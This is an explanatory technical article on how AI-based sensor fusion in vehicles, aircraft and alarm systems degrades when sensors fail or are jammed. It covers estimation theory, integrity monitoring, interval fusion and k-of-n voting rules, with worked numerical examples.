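# Graceful degradation in AI-based sensor fusion when sensors fail or are jammed

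## What sensor fusion is and how sensors fail

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate or decision. Self-driving cars, aircraft, drones and military warning systems rely on it because each kind of sensor works badly in different conditions. Engineers call each kind of sensing, such as camera, radar, infrared or sound, a modality. Whether a system keeps working after it loses a sensor depends on how it combines the measurements and whether it detects the loss.

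A car may carry a camera, a LiDAR and a radar. In clear air, the camera captures colour and enough detail for software to tell a lorry from a road sign. It measures an object's direction precisely but its distance poorly. LiDAR times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves, and measures distance and speed well but sideways position less well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives the usual reasons for combining such sensors. A camera's direction and a radar's distance together fix a position that neither would fix alone. Two sensors that measure the same thing can check each other, and one can carry on when the other drops out. Some pairs also yield a quantity that neither sensor provides alone. For example, images from a single moving camera do not determine the scale of a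 scene, but an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, can fix the scale by supplying the distance the camera has travelled.

Fog affects LiDAR and cameras far more than radar. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), which presents a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog, explains why. Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres. They strongly scatter the LiDAR's infrared light, which has a wavelength of about one micrometre, but leave the radar's waves, which are about 4 millimetres long, almost undisturbed. The camera loses contrast exponentially with distance, as grey light from the fog replaces light from the object. The LiDAR's pulse has to cross the fog twice, so if visibility is 50 metres, meaning that an object at that range keeps 5 percent of its contrast, the LiDAR receives 5 percent of 5 percent, or one four-hundredth, of the power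 it would receive from that object in clear air. In the simulation, the LiDAR received essentially nothing from beyond about 36 metres.

Panwar and colleagues then tested a camera detector, trained only on clear images, on the foggy ones. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which rates how well a detector finds and classifies objects on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 69 in clear air to 27 in the densest fog. The share of vehicles that the detector found fell from 62 to 25 percent, while the share of its detections that were correct fell only from 81 to 69 percent. Most of the decline therefore came from missed vehicles, which someone watching only the detector's output could not notice.

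Fusion may gain little from a sensor that still works when the others are degraded. Panwar and colleagues deliberately left the radar data free of fog, yet adding radar to a camera and LiDAR detector raised its score in dense fog only from 65.5 to 66.3. They suggest the gain was small because the radar faced forwards and covered only 43 percent of the vehicles in range, and because the simulator gave no echo strength. These results are simulated and need checking in real fog.

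### Where the measurements meet

Software can merge sensor data at three stages. Early fusion merges the raw data. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) describes a common case, in which software projects the radar's points onto the camera image using a matrix that represents the radar's position and orientation relative to the camera. One network then processes the combined image. Early fusion keeps the most detail but requires the most precise alignment and timing.

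In late fusion, at the other end, each sensor has its own complete detector, and a final program reconciles the separate lists of objects. Mid-level fusion lies between the two. Each sensor has its own network that turns its data into features, which are arrays of numbers that training has made useful for the task, and the system merges those features. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most recent camera-radar models use mid-level fusion.

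Many driving systems merge sensor data on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the car divided into cells. LiDAR points are assigned to cells by their position. Camera pixels are harder to place because a pixel gives a direction but no distance. The software either estimates a depth for each pixel or uses learned weights to decide which parts of each image contribute to each cell. Radar adds distance and speed. Each cell then holds a set of numbers derived from all the sensors, and the layers that detect vehicles use only the grid.

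The choice of fusion stage matters a lot when a sensor fails. In late fusion, losing the camera removes its list of detected objects but leaves the LiDAR's intact, which is why *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) credits the method with robustness to partial sensor failure. With a merged grid, the later layers receive values unlike those in their training data, and their output depends on how the designers trained them. However, late fusion misses an object too faint for either detector alone, whereas earlier fusion might have combined the two faint signals. Gammelli and colleagues recommend feature-level fusion inside the vehicle, plus a separate path from raw data where safety demands one, such as an emergency brake that works directly from the radar. A fallback is a path or behaviour like this that needs only the surviving sensors.

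### What reaches the computer

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) sorts camera, LiDAR and radar faults by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. It follows the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 in distinguishing between a fault (an abnormal condition, such as a cracked lens), the error it causes (a wrong value) and the failure that may follow (a function stops doing its job). Sorting by origin helps engineers repair or prevent faults. But the fusion computer has only the sensor data, and faults with different origins can look the same in that data. For example, fog, mud on the window and an ageing laser all shorten a LiDAR's range. For fusion, it is therefore more useful to sort failures by their effect on the data the computer receives.

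- Nothing. A connector shakes loose, or a jammer drowns the signal. Satellite navigation (GNSS in general; GPS is the American system) is especially exposed, because the transmitters are some 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are very weak on arrival, so a modest transmitter nearby can overwhelm them. This ought to be the easy case. It stops being easy if the software treats "no data" as "no objects", since a dead sensor and an empty road then look identical.
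- Noisy data. Car radars share a band around 77 to 79 GHz. A radar's own echo weakens on the way out and again on the way back, whereas the signal of an oncoming car's radar makes only one trip and can arrive far stronger. It raises the background noise, and weak echoes, from a pedestrian for instance, sink into it.
- Partial data. Low sun shines into the camera. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the physical weaknesses of sensors, trace the effect to the light-sensitive material, which can release only a limited number of charges; past that limit the output sticks at its maximum. One patch of the image turns white and the rest stays good.
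- Late data. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a satellite position arrives 300 milliseconds after the receiver measured it. A car at 108 km/h has moved nine metres by then. The measurement is correct, for a moment that has passed, and does harm only if the software files it under its time of arrival.
- Misaligned data. Heat or vibration turns a camera by one degree on its mount. At 60 metres the camera's version of a car now lies about a metre to the side of the LiDAR's version. Both instruments work perfectly, and fusion may turn one car into two.
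- Plausible false data. Droplets close to a LiDAR can reflect more light than a distant object whose echo the fog has weakened, and the instrument then records a solid point in empty air. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) shows such points in recordings from real dense fog. They cluster unevenly around the sensor, and are most common where no solid object stands nearby. Keeping only the last echo of each pulse reduces them without removing them. Radar has an equivalent in ghost targets, which appear when waves bounce off reflective surroundings.

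These forms of failure can overlap. Dense fog, for example, gives a LiDAR partial, noisy and false data at once. This is one reason to treat availability (whether a sensor is delivering usable data now) as a matter of degree.

An attacker can bring about several of these conditions deliberately. Jamming drowns a sensor's signal in interference so that it delivers little or nothing. Spoofing feeds the sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. In the terms of Xiao and colleagues, jamming attacks availability and spoofing attacks integrity, by which they mean that a measurement correctly reflects the thing measured. (Navigation engineers use integrity more widely, for the trust that a user can place in an output, including a timely warning when not to use it.)

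Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing, because the receiver loses the satellites and, with them, its position. A spoofed receiver keeps producing positions in the normal format, and they may look correct, so the deception can be detected only by comparing them with another source. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What happens when an aircraft loses GPS?* describes how aircraft check the satellite position against ground beacons and inertial navigation, which starts from a known point and adds up every movement since. Inertial errors also add up, so the inertial position slowly drifts. This drift limits how long inertial navigation can serve as a fallback. It also weakens the check, because a false satellite position that diverges no faster than the drift will not stand out. Jamming can also be hard to notice, since interference too weak to cut the signal off may only make the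 measurements worse. Xiao and colleagues conclude that sensor fusion cannot completely defend a system against such attacks.

### Graceful, abrupt and silent

In older engineering usage, which *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) follows, graceful degradation means shutting down less important programs so that the critical ones keep running. For sensing, Gammelli and colleagues say informally that performance "should bend under adverse conditions but not break." A stricter definition requires that performance fall no further than the lost information forces it to, and that the system report the loss.

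The fog experiment shows how much work the word "forces" does. Panwar and colleagues also trained the same camera detector on foggy images, and in the densest fog it scored 65, against 27 for the version trained in clear air. Of the 42 points that the first detector lost, then, only about five were beyond recovery. The rest went because its training had contained no fog. (The comparison probably flatters the second detector somewhat, as simulated fog also hides distracting background.)

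Abrupt collapse is the opposite of graceful degradation. As soon as sensor data is lost, performance drops far below what the remaining data could support, sometimes to nothing. In silent degradation, performance falls while the output, its stated confidence and the status display stay the same, so nobody has a reason to slow down, look again or take over. A collapse can also be silent, but many are easy to notice because objects vanish from the display or the software stops.

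Sensor fusion can hide a failure even when it works well. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods which reduce the weight of a degraded sensor hide the degradation without identifying which sensor is faulty or why. The car keeps driving normally, but it has no backup for the next fault.

### What the system can do about it

The mildest response to a sensor problem is to keep operating with greater uncertainty. Gammelli and colleagues describe a storm in which a camera's measurements keep failing a consistency test while the radar's pass. The software assigns the camera a larger error, relies more on the radar, and sends the increased uncertainty to the planner, which can then leave more room. If the main method cannot work without the lost sensor, the system switches to a fallback.

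The system can also reduce the task. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists lowering the speed, shrinking the workspace and disabling any skill that needs the missing sensor. It requires the reduced mode to have an explicit boundary, so a robot that does its usual job less well does not qualify.

Beyond that, the system can stop or hand over control to a human driver, a remote operator or a separate computer. In standards for cars, a minimal risk condition is a state, typically standing still, that a vehicle enters to lower the risk when it cannot finish its trip. The manoeuvre that gets it there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) separates fail-operational systems, which continue at full performance after a fault, from fail-degraded ones, which continue at reduced performance, and fail-safe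 ones, which give up the task and bring the vehicle to safety. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that a car that must keep driving after a fault needs different remaining capabilities from one that only has to reach a minimal risk condition. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) has five modes, from normal driving through a detour, a comfort stop and a safe stop to an emergency stop.

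Stopping can create new dangers. A car that halts in its lane in fog becomes a hazard to other traffic, and for a robot holding up a patient, stopping abruptly may be the worst option. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports the view that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than a "safe state" allows, and finds that standards differ even on who should bring it about. SAE's J3016 allows either a user or the automated system to do so, ISO/TR 4804 assigns the task to the system, and ISO 21448 does not specify who is responsible.

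Sources also differ on how a sensor should return to service. In the storm example, the camera regains its weight automatically once its measurements pass the test again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for the condition to be resolved and permission renewed before a robot resumes, with a cap on automatic attempts. Automatic return seems reasonable for a wet lens. It is riskier after spoofing, because measurements that look normal again may come from the attacker.

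### A floor for performance

A fused system that has lost a sensor should do at least as well as one designed for the surviving sensors alone. This is a better test of graceful degradation than comparing the system with its own undamaged score, because some of the drop from that score is unavoidable. Suppose a camera and LiDAR detector scores 70 with both sensors and 55 without the camera. If a detector built for LiDAR alone scores 62, the missing camera cannot explain the seven-point gap between the two detectors.

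When its camera fails, a system that fuses camera and LiDAR data should perform at least as well as a LiDAR-only detector. This requirement is modest, since a designer could meet it by keeping a LiDAR-only detector as a fallback, although that takes extra computing power and works only if the system detects the failure in time. Fused networks can still fall short when training has left them over-reliant on one sensor, a fault known as modality dominance. A fair comparison needs similar training data and the same test scenes for both systems. The requirement also applies to partial loss. A camera half covered in mud still provides some information, and a system that performs worse with it than without it should have ignored it. The requirement does not cover reporting, so a system can meet it comfortably and still degrade without warning.

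## Estimation theory for missing and faulty measurements

For simple models, estimation theory gives an exact value for the floor described above, which is the smallest error that the surviving measurements allow. It also gives the error that results when software keeps using an outdated description of a sensor.

### Weighting two sensors

Suppose a LiDAR and a camera both measure the distance to the car ahead. The LiDAR's errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre and the camera's 2 metres. Both average to zero, and they are independent. The software gives the LiDAR reading a weight w and the camera reading a weight 1 − w. Because the errors are independent, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the combined estimate is the sum of the two sensors' variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight, or w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4. This is smallest when w is 0.8.

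In general, the best weight for a sensor is proportional to one divided by its variance, a rule called inverse-variance weighting. Here the inverse variances are 1 for the LiDAR and ¼ for the camera, so their weights are 80 and 20 percent. The fused variance is one divided by the sum of the inverse variances, or 1/1.25 = 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. This is lower than the LiDAR's 1 metre, even though the camera is only half as accurate as the LiDAR.

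If the LiDAR fails and the software detects the failure, the system relies on the camera alone, and the error more than doubles to 2 metres. This is graceful degradation in the strict sense, because the system reports the 2-metre error and no method could do better with this camera reading alone.

Now suppose that dirt on the LiDAR's window raises its error to 10 metres while the software still assumes 1 metre. The LiDAR keeps its 80 percent weight, so the true variance of the fused estimate is 0.64 × 100 + 0.04 × 4, or about 64, and the true error is about 8 metres. The system still reports 0.89 metres, because it calculates the reported error from the assumed variances, not the readings. The true distance should lie within two reported standard deviations of the estimate 95 percent of the time, but now does so about 18 percent of the time.

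Much milder degradation also does harm. Once the LiDAR's true error passes about 2.4 metres, the fused estimate is worse than the camera alone. A designer might guard against this by always treating the LiDAR as less accurate than it is, say with an error of 3 metres. The table compares the options, in metres.

| How the software treats the LiDAR | Reported error | True error, healthy LiDAR (1 m) | True error, degraded LiDAR (10 m) |
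|---|---|---|---|
| Always as a 1 m sensor | 0.89 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Always as a 3 m sensor | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Always ignores it | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Updates its assumed error to the true one | 0.89 healthy, 1.96 degraded | 0.89 | 1.96 |

Software that is always cautious limits the damage, but it is less accurate on clear days and still understates the error by half when the LiDAR degrades. Only the software that tracks the sensor's condition does well in both cases.

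Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Fusion*, built a system on this principle to locate vehicles and robots. Each camera, LiDAR, inertial, wheel or satellite measurement enters one shared calculation as an optional term. The software drops the term or lowers its weight when the measurement fails checks specific to its sensor, for instance when a wheel appears to slip. They warn that fixed weights can bias the estimate or make the system lose track of its position. In their comparison of 13 earlier systems, eight had no mechanism for degraded sensors and four had one only for LiDAR.

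### Predicting through a gap

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity over time, extends the example beyond a single moment by adding a prediction at every step. In its simplest form, it assumes that the quantity is multiplied by a known factor a at each step and receives a random disturbance with variance q. If the current estimate has variance P, the prediction has variance a²P + q. When a measurement with variance r arrives, the filter moves its prediction a fraction of the way towards the measurement. This fraction, called the gain, is (a²P + q) / (a²P + q + r). The update is again inverse-variance weighting, with the prediction treated as one of the sensors.

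*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) treats a missing measurement as a dummy measurement whose variance grows without limit. The gain then shrinks to zero, so the Kalman filter keeps its prediction and the prediction's larger variance. The filter therefore needs no special procedure for a missing sensor, only a correct signal that the measurement is missing. If the software passes on a zero, or repeats the last good reading as if it were new, the filter will treat that number as fresh evidence and report too small a variance.

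In the earlier LiDAR and camera example, suppose the distance to the car ahead changes unpredictably by about 1 metre per step (a = 1, q = 1). With both sensors working, the filter's error settles at 0.72 metres. With the camera alone, it settles at 1.25 metres, well below the 2-metre error of a single camera reading, because the filter also uses earlier readings. If both sensors drop out, the error grows to 3.2 metres after ten steps.

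The error grows far faster in an unstable system, where it multiplies unless corrected, like the tilt of a balancing robot. With a growth factor of 1.2 per step and the same starting point, the error reaches about 10 metres after ten missed steps.

Sinopoli and colleagues assumed that each measurement arrives with probability p, independently of the others. They showed that for a scalar system of this kind, the expected squared error stays bounded only if p is greater than 1 − 1/a². For a = 1.2, the threshold is about 0.31. Each missed measurement multiplies the squared error by a², while each miss added to a run multiplies the probability of that run by 1 − p. If a²(1 − p) is less than 1, long gaps become rare faster than the error grows, so the expected error stays bounded. In their simulation of a system with a growth factor of 1.25, where the threshold is 0.36, raising the arrival rate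 from just below the threshold to just above it cut the error roughly a thousandfold.

The result also shows the value of knowing which measurements are missing. Sinopoli and colleagues compared their filter, which recalculates its gain after every arrival or miss, with one that keeps a constant gain. By their formula, a filter that always uses the gain suited to perfect reception would need about 45 percent of the measurements in this example, while theirs would need 36 percent.

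The threshold depends on how the error is averaged, as Censi (2009) showed in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, so it should not be read as the point where a system breaks down. The expected size of the error, without squaring, stays bounded whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/a, which is only 0.17 for a = 1.2. Other reasonable ways of averaging the uncertainty give different thresholds, or none. A later paper, *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2009), which has the same main title as the one by Sinopoli and colleagues, considered the weaker requirement that very large errors remain improbable at all times. It found that the threshold for this requirement is never higher than the one for a bounded average.

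If only one measurement in four arrives and a is 1.2, the expected squared error is infinite. Yet if the LiDAR and camera readings arrive together or not at all, the filter's standard deviation would stay below 11 metres at about 96 percent of steps. The average is infinite because of rare, very long gaps between measurements, so it warns a designer about the worst moments but is a poor guide to ordinary performance. When errors do not multiply (a = 1), the threshold is zero, so any constant arrival rate above zero keeps the average bounded.

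Systems with several interacting quantities are harder to analyse. Sinopoli and colleagues could give only upper and lower limits for the threshold in general, and *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) later computed it exactly for a broad class of systems. Timing is one complication, because some systems reveal one combination of their variables at even-numbered steps and another at odd-numbered steps, and the filter needs readings from both. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, proved that taking measurements at slightly random times removes this problem, so that the threshold depends only on the fastest-growing error, as in the simple case.

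The weakest assumption for real sensors is that losses are independent, a limitation Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledged. Fog and tunnels cause long runs of missing measurements. If a sensor loses 10 percent of its readings independently, the probability of losing ten given readings in a row is one in ten billion. A car that spends 10 percent of its journey in a tunnel loses the same share of its satellite positions, but consecutively. Losses can also depend on what the system is measuring. Sinopoli and colleagues give the example of a fleeing target near the edge of a sensor network, where readings become scarce just as the target is about to escape.

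### Testing a measurement against its prediction

A filter can skip a missing measurement, but a faulty one looks normal when it arrives. The usual check squares the difference between each reading and the filter's prediction, then divides by the expected variance, which is the prediction's variance plus the sensor's. If the models are right and the errors follow the normal distribution, the result follows a chi-square distribution, and the engineer can choose a limit that healthy readings exceed only rarely. When the reading is a single number, 1 percent of healthy readings exceed 6.63, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.6 standard deviations. The camera in the storm described above failed this consistency test.

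Suppose the software uses the camera reading to predict the LiDAR reading. The expected variance of their difference is 1 + 4 = 5, so the test raises an alarm when they disagree by more than about 5.8 metres. The dirty LiDAR with a true error of 10 metres fails this test 57 percent of the time. A single comparison therefore often misses the fault, but if the errors are independent from one reading to the next, the chance that the LiDAR passes five times in a row is about 1.4 percent. The alarm does not identify the faulty sensor, because the test measures only the difference between the two readings. To identify it, the software needs a third source, such as a prediction built on earlier readings.

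Gammelli and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of each sensor's test value, because a sensor whose noise slowly increases will raise the average before any single reading looks clearly wrong. If the errors look like noise, the remedy is to assume a larger error for that sensor. If they look like a constant offset, the software can estimate the offset along with the position.

Slow drift is harder to catch, because the prediction drifts too. Suppose a filter tracks a stationary object using a LiDAR with a typical error of 1 metre, and allows for the object to wander by about 22 centimetres per step. Its gain settles at 0.2. If the LiDAR's readings start to drift by 5 centimetres per step, each reading pulls the estimate slightly in the wrong direction, and the next prediction starts from there. The gap between reading and prediction therefore levels off at 25 centimetres on average,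 far below the alarm limit of 2.9 metres. The share of readings that fail the test rises from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, too little to notice, but after 200 steps the estimate is almost 10 metres wrong.

Even the moving average is of little use, because the drift raises the average test value by only 5 percent, and distinguishing this from chance would take several thousand readings. Averaging the signed differences before squaring them is more sensitive, since a drifting sensor always errs in the same direction. But this would still need about 180 readings to give a clear result, and by then the error has reached nearly 9 metres. A second sensor that does not drift would expose the fault much sooner, as long as the software compares the two sensors directly. If it compares the second sensor only with the filter's prediction, and the drift has already shifted that prediction, the healthy sensor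 will fail the test instead of the drifting one.

### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation has developed this kind of check furthest, because a satellite can broadcast a wrong signal for up to two hours before ground controllers detect and correct it. Aircraft receivers therefore run their own test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position, because it must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With only four, it can always find a position and clock error that fit the signals, even when the signals are wrong. As the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains, a fifth satellite may reveal that the measured distances are inconsistent, and a sixth may allow the receiver to identify the faulty satellite. The receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and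 check whether the measurements from the other five are consistent. According to the FAA (2009), the American aviation regulator, a barometric altimeter can replace one satellite for either task.

Passing the test does not guarantee a small error, since a fault may be just small enough to go undetected. The receiver therefore also calculates a protection level, a distance that the position error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability, even if the test has missed a fault. Pilots may use the position for a manoeuvre only if the protection level is smaller than that manoeuvre's alert limit.

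For example, the test on the LiDAR and camera raises an alarm when their measurements differ by more than 5.8 metres. Random noise can hide a larger offset, and a 12.7-metre offset in the LiDAR would still go undetected one time in a thousand. Because the LiDAR has a weight of 80 percent, that offset would move the fused estimate by about 10 metres. Adding nearly 3 metres for ordinary noise gives a protection level of about 13 metres, more than fourteen times the reported error of 0.89 metres. Most of that distance comes from having only one other sensor to check against, and additional independent sensors would reduce it. In aviation, the permitted probabilities are much smaller than one in a thousand.

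A warning must also arrive in time to be useful, so the standards set a time to alert. The ARAIM TSG is a group of American and European specialists working on an advanced form of RAIM. For certain precise landing approaches, its *ARAIM milestone 2 report* requires that the pilot receive a warning within six seconds of the position becoming hazardously misleading. This rules out any test that must average over several minutes.

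### Fusing intervals

All the methods so far need a statistical description of each sensor's errors. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, required only that each sensor deliver an interval, that a working sensor's interval always contain the true value, and that at most f of the n sensors be faulty. The true value must then lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The software finds the smallest and largest values that do so and returns the range between them. In effect, it sorts the endpoints of all the intervals and counts how many intervals contain each point.

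Suppose four sensors give the distance to the car ahead as 47 to 51, 49 to 57, 50 to 58 and 57.1 to 61 metres, and at most one of them is faulty. The true distance must then lie in at least three of the intervals, and only distances between 50 and 51 metres do. The last sensor's interval does not overlap this range, so that sensor must be faulty.

The number of faulty sensors the method tolerates depends on how they fail. The resulting interval always contains the true value as long as no more than f sensors are faulty, but it may be too wide to use. Marzullo proved that if fewer than half the sensors are faulty, the result is no wider than the interval of at least one of the sensors. This helps only if the software can recognise an absurdly wide interval, because that one sensor may be faulty. If it cannot, fewer than a third of the sensors can be faulty, so tolerating one fault takes four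 sensors. If every failed sensor signals its failure, one working sensor is enough. With seven sensors, the method tolerates six signalled failures, three unsignalled ones if the software can reject excessively wide intervals, and two if it cannot.

Rushby's *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (2002) explains why an announced failure does so little harm. The software removes the sensor from the calculation, which reduces both the number of sensors and the number of faults it still has to allow for. Rushby used a computer to check the proof that the result contains the true value. He also described how a small change in one reading can make the result jump. If the last sensor's interval in the example shifts by just 20 centimetres, to between 56.9 and 60.8 metres, it overlaps with two of the others, and the result changes from 50–51 to 50–57 metres. The wider result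 is correct, since either the first or the last sensor could now be wrong, but such a jump could jolt the brakes or steering. Rushby preferred a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, which gives 50–57 metres in both cases. It gives up some precision so that small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result.

A designer who uses intervals must also decide what the machine should do when it is uncertain. In Marzullo's example, a chemical reactor should open its relief valve if any pressure in the interval is too high, but add a catalyst only if every pressure in the interval is high enough. A car could likewise brake if any distance in the interval is too short, but overtake only if every distance is long enough.

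When sensors fail and recover, the software may read several of them while each is wrong, even if only one is faulty at any time. Marzullo's guarantee then holds only if no more than f different sensors fail while the software collects its readings. A loose connector or passing spray could cause enough brief faults to break that condition.

### Shared causes and wrong noise models

Safety calculations for redundant sensors usually assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose three sensors, including a LiDAR and a camera, each fail on one trip in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail together on about three trips in a million. But if a tenth of the LiDAR's and camera's failures come from snow that blinds both, snow alone disables both on 100 trips in a million. Making each sensor more reliable on its own will hardly change that figure. Engineers call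 this common-cause failure. In 2009, all three speed sensors on an Air France Airbus became faulty at the same time, so the redundancy gave no protection.

Snow can also cause fault tests to reject the one sensor that still works. Suppose a lorry 35 metres ahead throws up a cloud of snow, and both the LiDAR and the camera place a solid surface at 20 metres. Because they agree, comparing them reveals no fault. The radar, whose longer waves pass through the snow, reports 35 metres. Interval fusion that allows for one fault among three sensors returns 20 metres and declares the radar faulty. The calculation is correct, but it allowed for only one fault and there were two. Spoofing can defeat a satellite receiver in the same way if all the false signals are consistent with one false position. If the sensors report no object at all, the software also has to decide how strongly that indicates nothing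 is there, which matters most for alarms.

Weaker links between sensors do less damage but are easy to overlook. If the LiDAR's and the camera's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the fused error is 1.06 metres instead of the reported 0.89, which is worse than the LiDAR's 1 metre alone. With perfectly correlated errors, it is 1.2 metres. Gammelli and colleagues list several sources of such links, including a shared map and a data stream that already contains another sensor's measurements, which leads the software to count the same evidence twice. When the correlation is unknown, they recommend covariance intersection, a cautious way of combining estimates that does not understate the fused error, provided the inputs' stated errors are right. In the one-dimensional example, it returns the LiDAR reading with its error of 1 metre. It improves accuracy only when each sensor is better at measuring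 something different, such as direction for a camera and distance for a radar.

Combining sensors that work on different physical principles is the best defence against failures with a shared cause, but a camera, a LiDAR and a radar may still depend on the same power supply, clock and computer.

A wrong noise model also undermines these methods, because the same assumed variance sets both a sensor's weight and the limit for its fault test. If the variance is too small, the sensor gets too much weight and its healthy readings fail the test too often. Engineers may then raise the variance to reduce false alarms, and the test misses real faults. In the LiDAR and camera example, raising the LiDAR's assumed error from 1 to 3 metres moves the alarm limit from 5.8 to 9.3 metres. The chi-square limits also assume normally distributed errors, which are almost never far from zero, whereas a reflection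 or a ghost target can cause a radar error of tens of metres.

Interval fusion needs no such distribution, but its intervals must still be wide enough. If the dirty LiDAR has a true error of 10 metres but still reports its distance to within 3 metres either way, its interval contains the true distance only about 24 percent of the time. The rest of the time it counts as a faulty sensor, and the software can detect this only if enough other sensors contradict it.

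## How losing a sensor changes an alarm decision

An alarm system turns its measurements into one yes-or-no decision, such as whether to warn a ship's crew of an approaching boat or to shut down a reactor. Many designers use a corroboration rule, also called a k-of-n rule, to stop a single faulty sensor from raising the alarm. Under this rule, the alarm sounds only if at least k of the n sensors detect something. A k-of-n rule is the best way to combine the votes of independent, equally good sensors, according to *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013). When a sensor fails, n falls by one and the system may need a different k. If the software does not register the loss, it keeps using the k that was chosen for the original number of sensors.

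### Three states for each sensor

Suppose three independent sensors guard a harbour, and the system decides once an hour whether to raise an alarm. If a threat is present, each sensor detects it with probability 0.9. If there is no threat, each sensor reports one with probability 0.05. The system raises the alarm if at least two sensors report a threat. When a threat is present, all three sensors detect it with probability 0.729 (0.9³) and exactly two detect it with probability 0.243 (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the system detects 97.2 percent of threats. The same calculation with 0.05 gives a false-alarm probability of 0.7 percent per decision, or about one false alarm every six days.

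If one of the three sensors fails, software that has only two states for a sensor, "detects" and "does not detect", must put the failed sensor in one of them. If it counts the sensor as "does not detect", both remaining sensors have to agree to raise an alarm, and detection falls to 81 percent. If it counts the sensor as "detects", either remaining sensor can raise the alarm alone. Detection then rises to 99 percent, but the system produces more than two false alarms a day.

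| State of the system | Effective rule | Threats detected | False-alarm probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sensors work | 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| One dead, counted as "does not detect" | 2-of-2 | 81% | 0.25% |
| One dead, counted as "detects" | 1-of-2 | 99% | 9.75% |

After a second failure, the alarm either can never sound or never stops, depending on the treatment, although the one remaining sensor could still detect 90 percent of threats with 5 percent false alarms. An attacker who can jam two sensors could exploit either treatment.

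With a third state, "unavailable", the software can apply a rule suited to the remaining sensors and calculate the correct probability of a threat. Suppose a threat is present in 1 percent of hours. If two sensors detect something while the third works and detects nothing, the probability of a threat is 26 percent. If the third sensor is dead, the probability is 77 percent, because there is no negative reading to lower it. Two-state software that counts the dead sensor as "does not detect" treats these two cases as identical.

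To tell a failed sensor from an empty harbour, the system needs regular reports from each sensor, even when the sensor detects nothing. These reports are still not enough, because a camera covered in mud may keep reporting that it detects nothing.

### Who chooses the new rule, and when

The choice between 81 percent detection and almost ten percent false alarms depends on how bad a missed threat is compared with a false alarm. The two rules differ only when one surviving sensor detects something and the other does not. In that case the probability of a threat is 1.9 percent, so raising the alarm is worthwhile if a missed threat is more than about 52 times as bad as a false alarm. Similarly, 2-of-3 was the best rule for the intact system if a missed threat was between about 3 and 500 times as bad. Designers who chose 2-of-3 may therefore need different rules after losing a sensor. One who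 considers a missed threat 10 times as bad should now require both surviving sensors to agree, and one who considers it 200 times as bad should let either raise the alarm.

Weighing missed threats against false alarms is a judgement about harm, so whoever is responsible for the consequences, such as a commander, an operating company or a regulator, should make it, rather than the programmer who writes the voting code. They should make it before a sensor fails, because an operator who has just lost one while a possible threat approaches is badly placed to do so.

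*Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, a document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes reactors with four separate measurement channels for each safety quantity. Any two channels can shut the reactor down. Staff can bypass one channel for testing or repair, which changes the rule from 2-of-4 to 2-of-3. An interlock prevents them from bypassing a second channel for the same quantity. With 2-of-3, one further failure can neither block a necessary shutdown nor cause a needless one. The NRC therefore treats 2-of-3 as the minimum, provided the plant has shown that its channels are sufficiently independent.

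The alternative is to set the lost channel to "trip", so that it counts as a vote for shutdown and any one of the other three can complete the pair. Curtiss-Wright's *RPS Test Box Fact Sheet* (2023), a supplier's leaflet, reports that some plants test this way but many now use the bypass, which the regulator allows for a limited time. The harbour sensors show the difference. Four of them under a 2-of-4 rule would detect 99.6 percent of threats with 1.4 percent false alarms. Bypassing one would give 97.2 and 0.7 percent, and setting it to trip would give 99.9 and 14.3 percent. (Reactor channels are far more reliable than these sensors, so the real differences are smaller.)

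The rules also limit how long staff may take. Specifications from Excel Services (1998) give them one hour to put a failed channel into bypass or trip, whereas the NRC's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Instrumentation*, written for a different protection system, requires them to put the channel into trip within 12 hours. If a plant cannot keep the required redundancy, the NRC requires staff to move the plant to a safe condition within a specified time. The regulator and the designers set the options in advance, and the staff on site choose among them. A missile warning system or a car may have only seconds, which is too little time for a person to choose, so the software has to apply a rule that someone approved beforehand.

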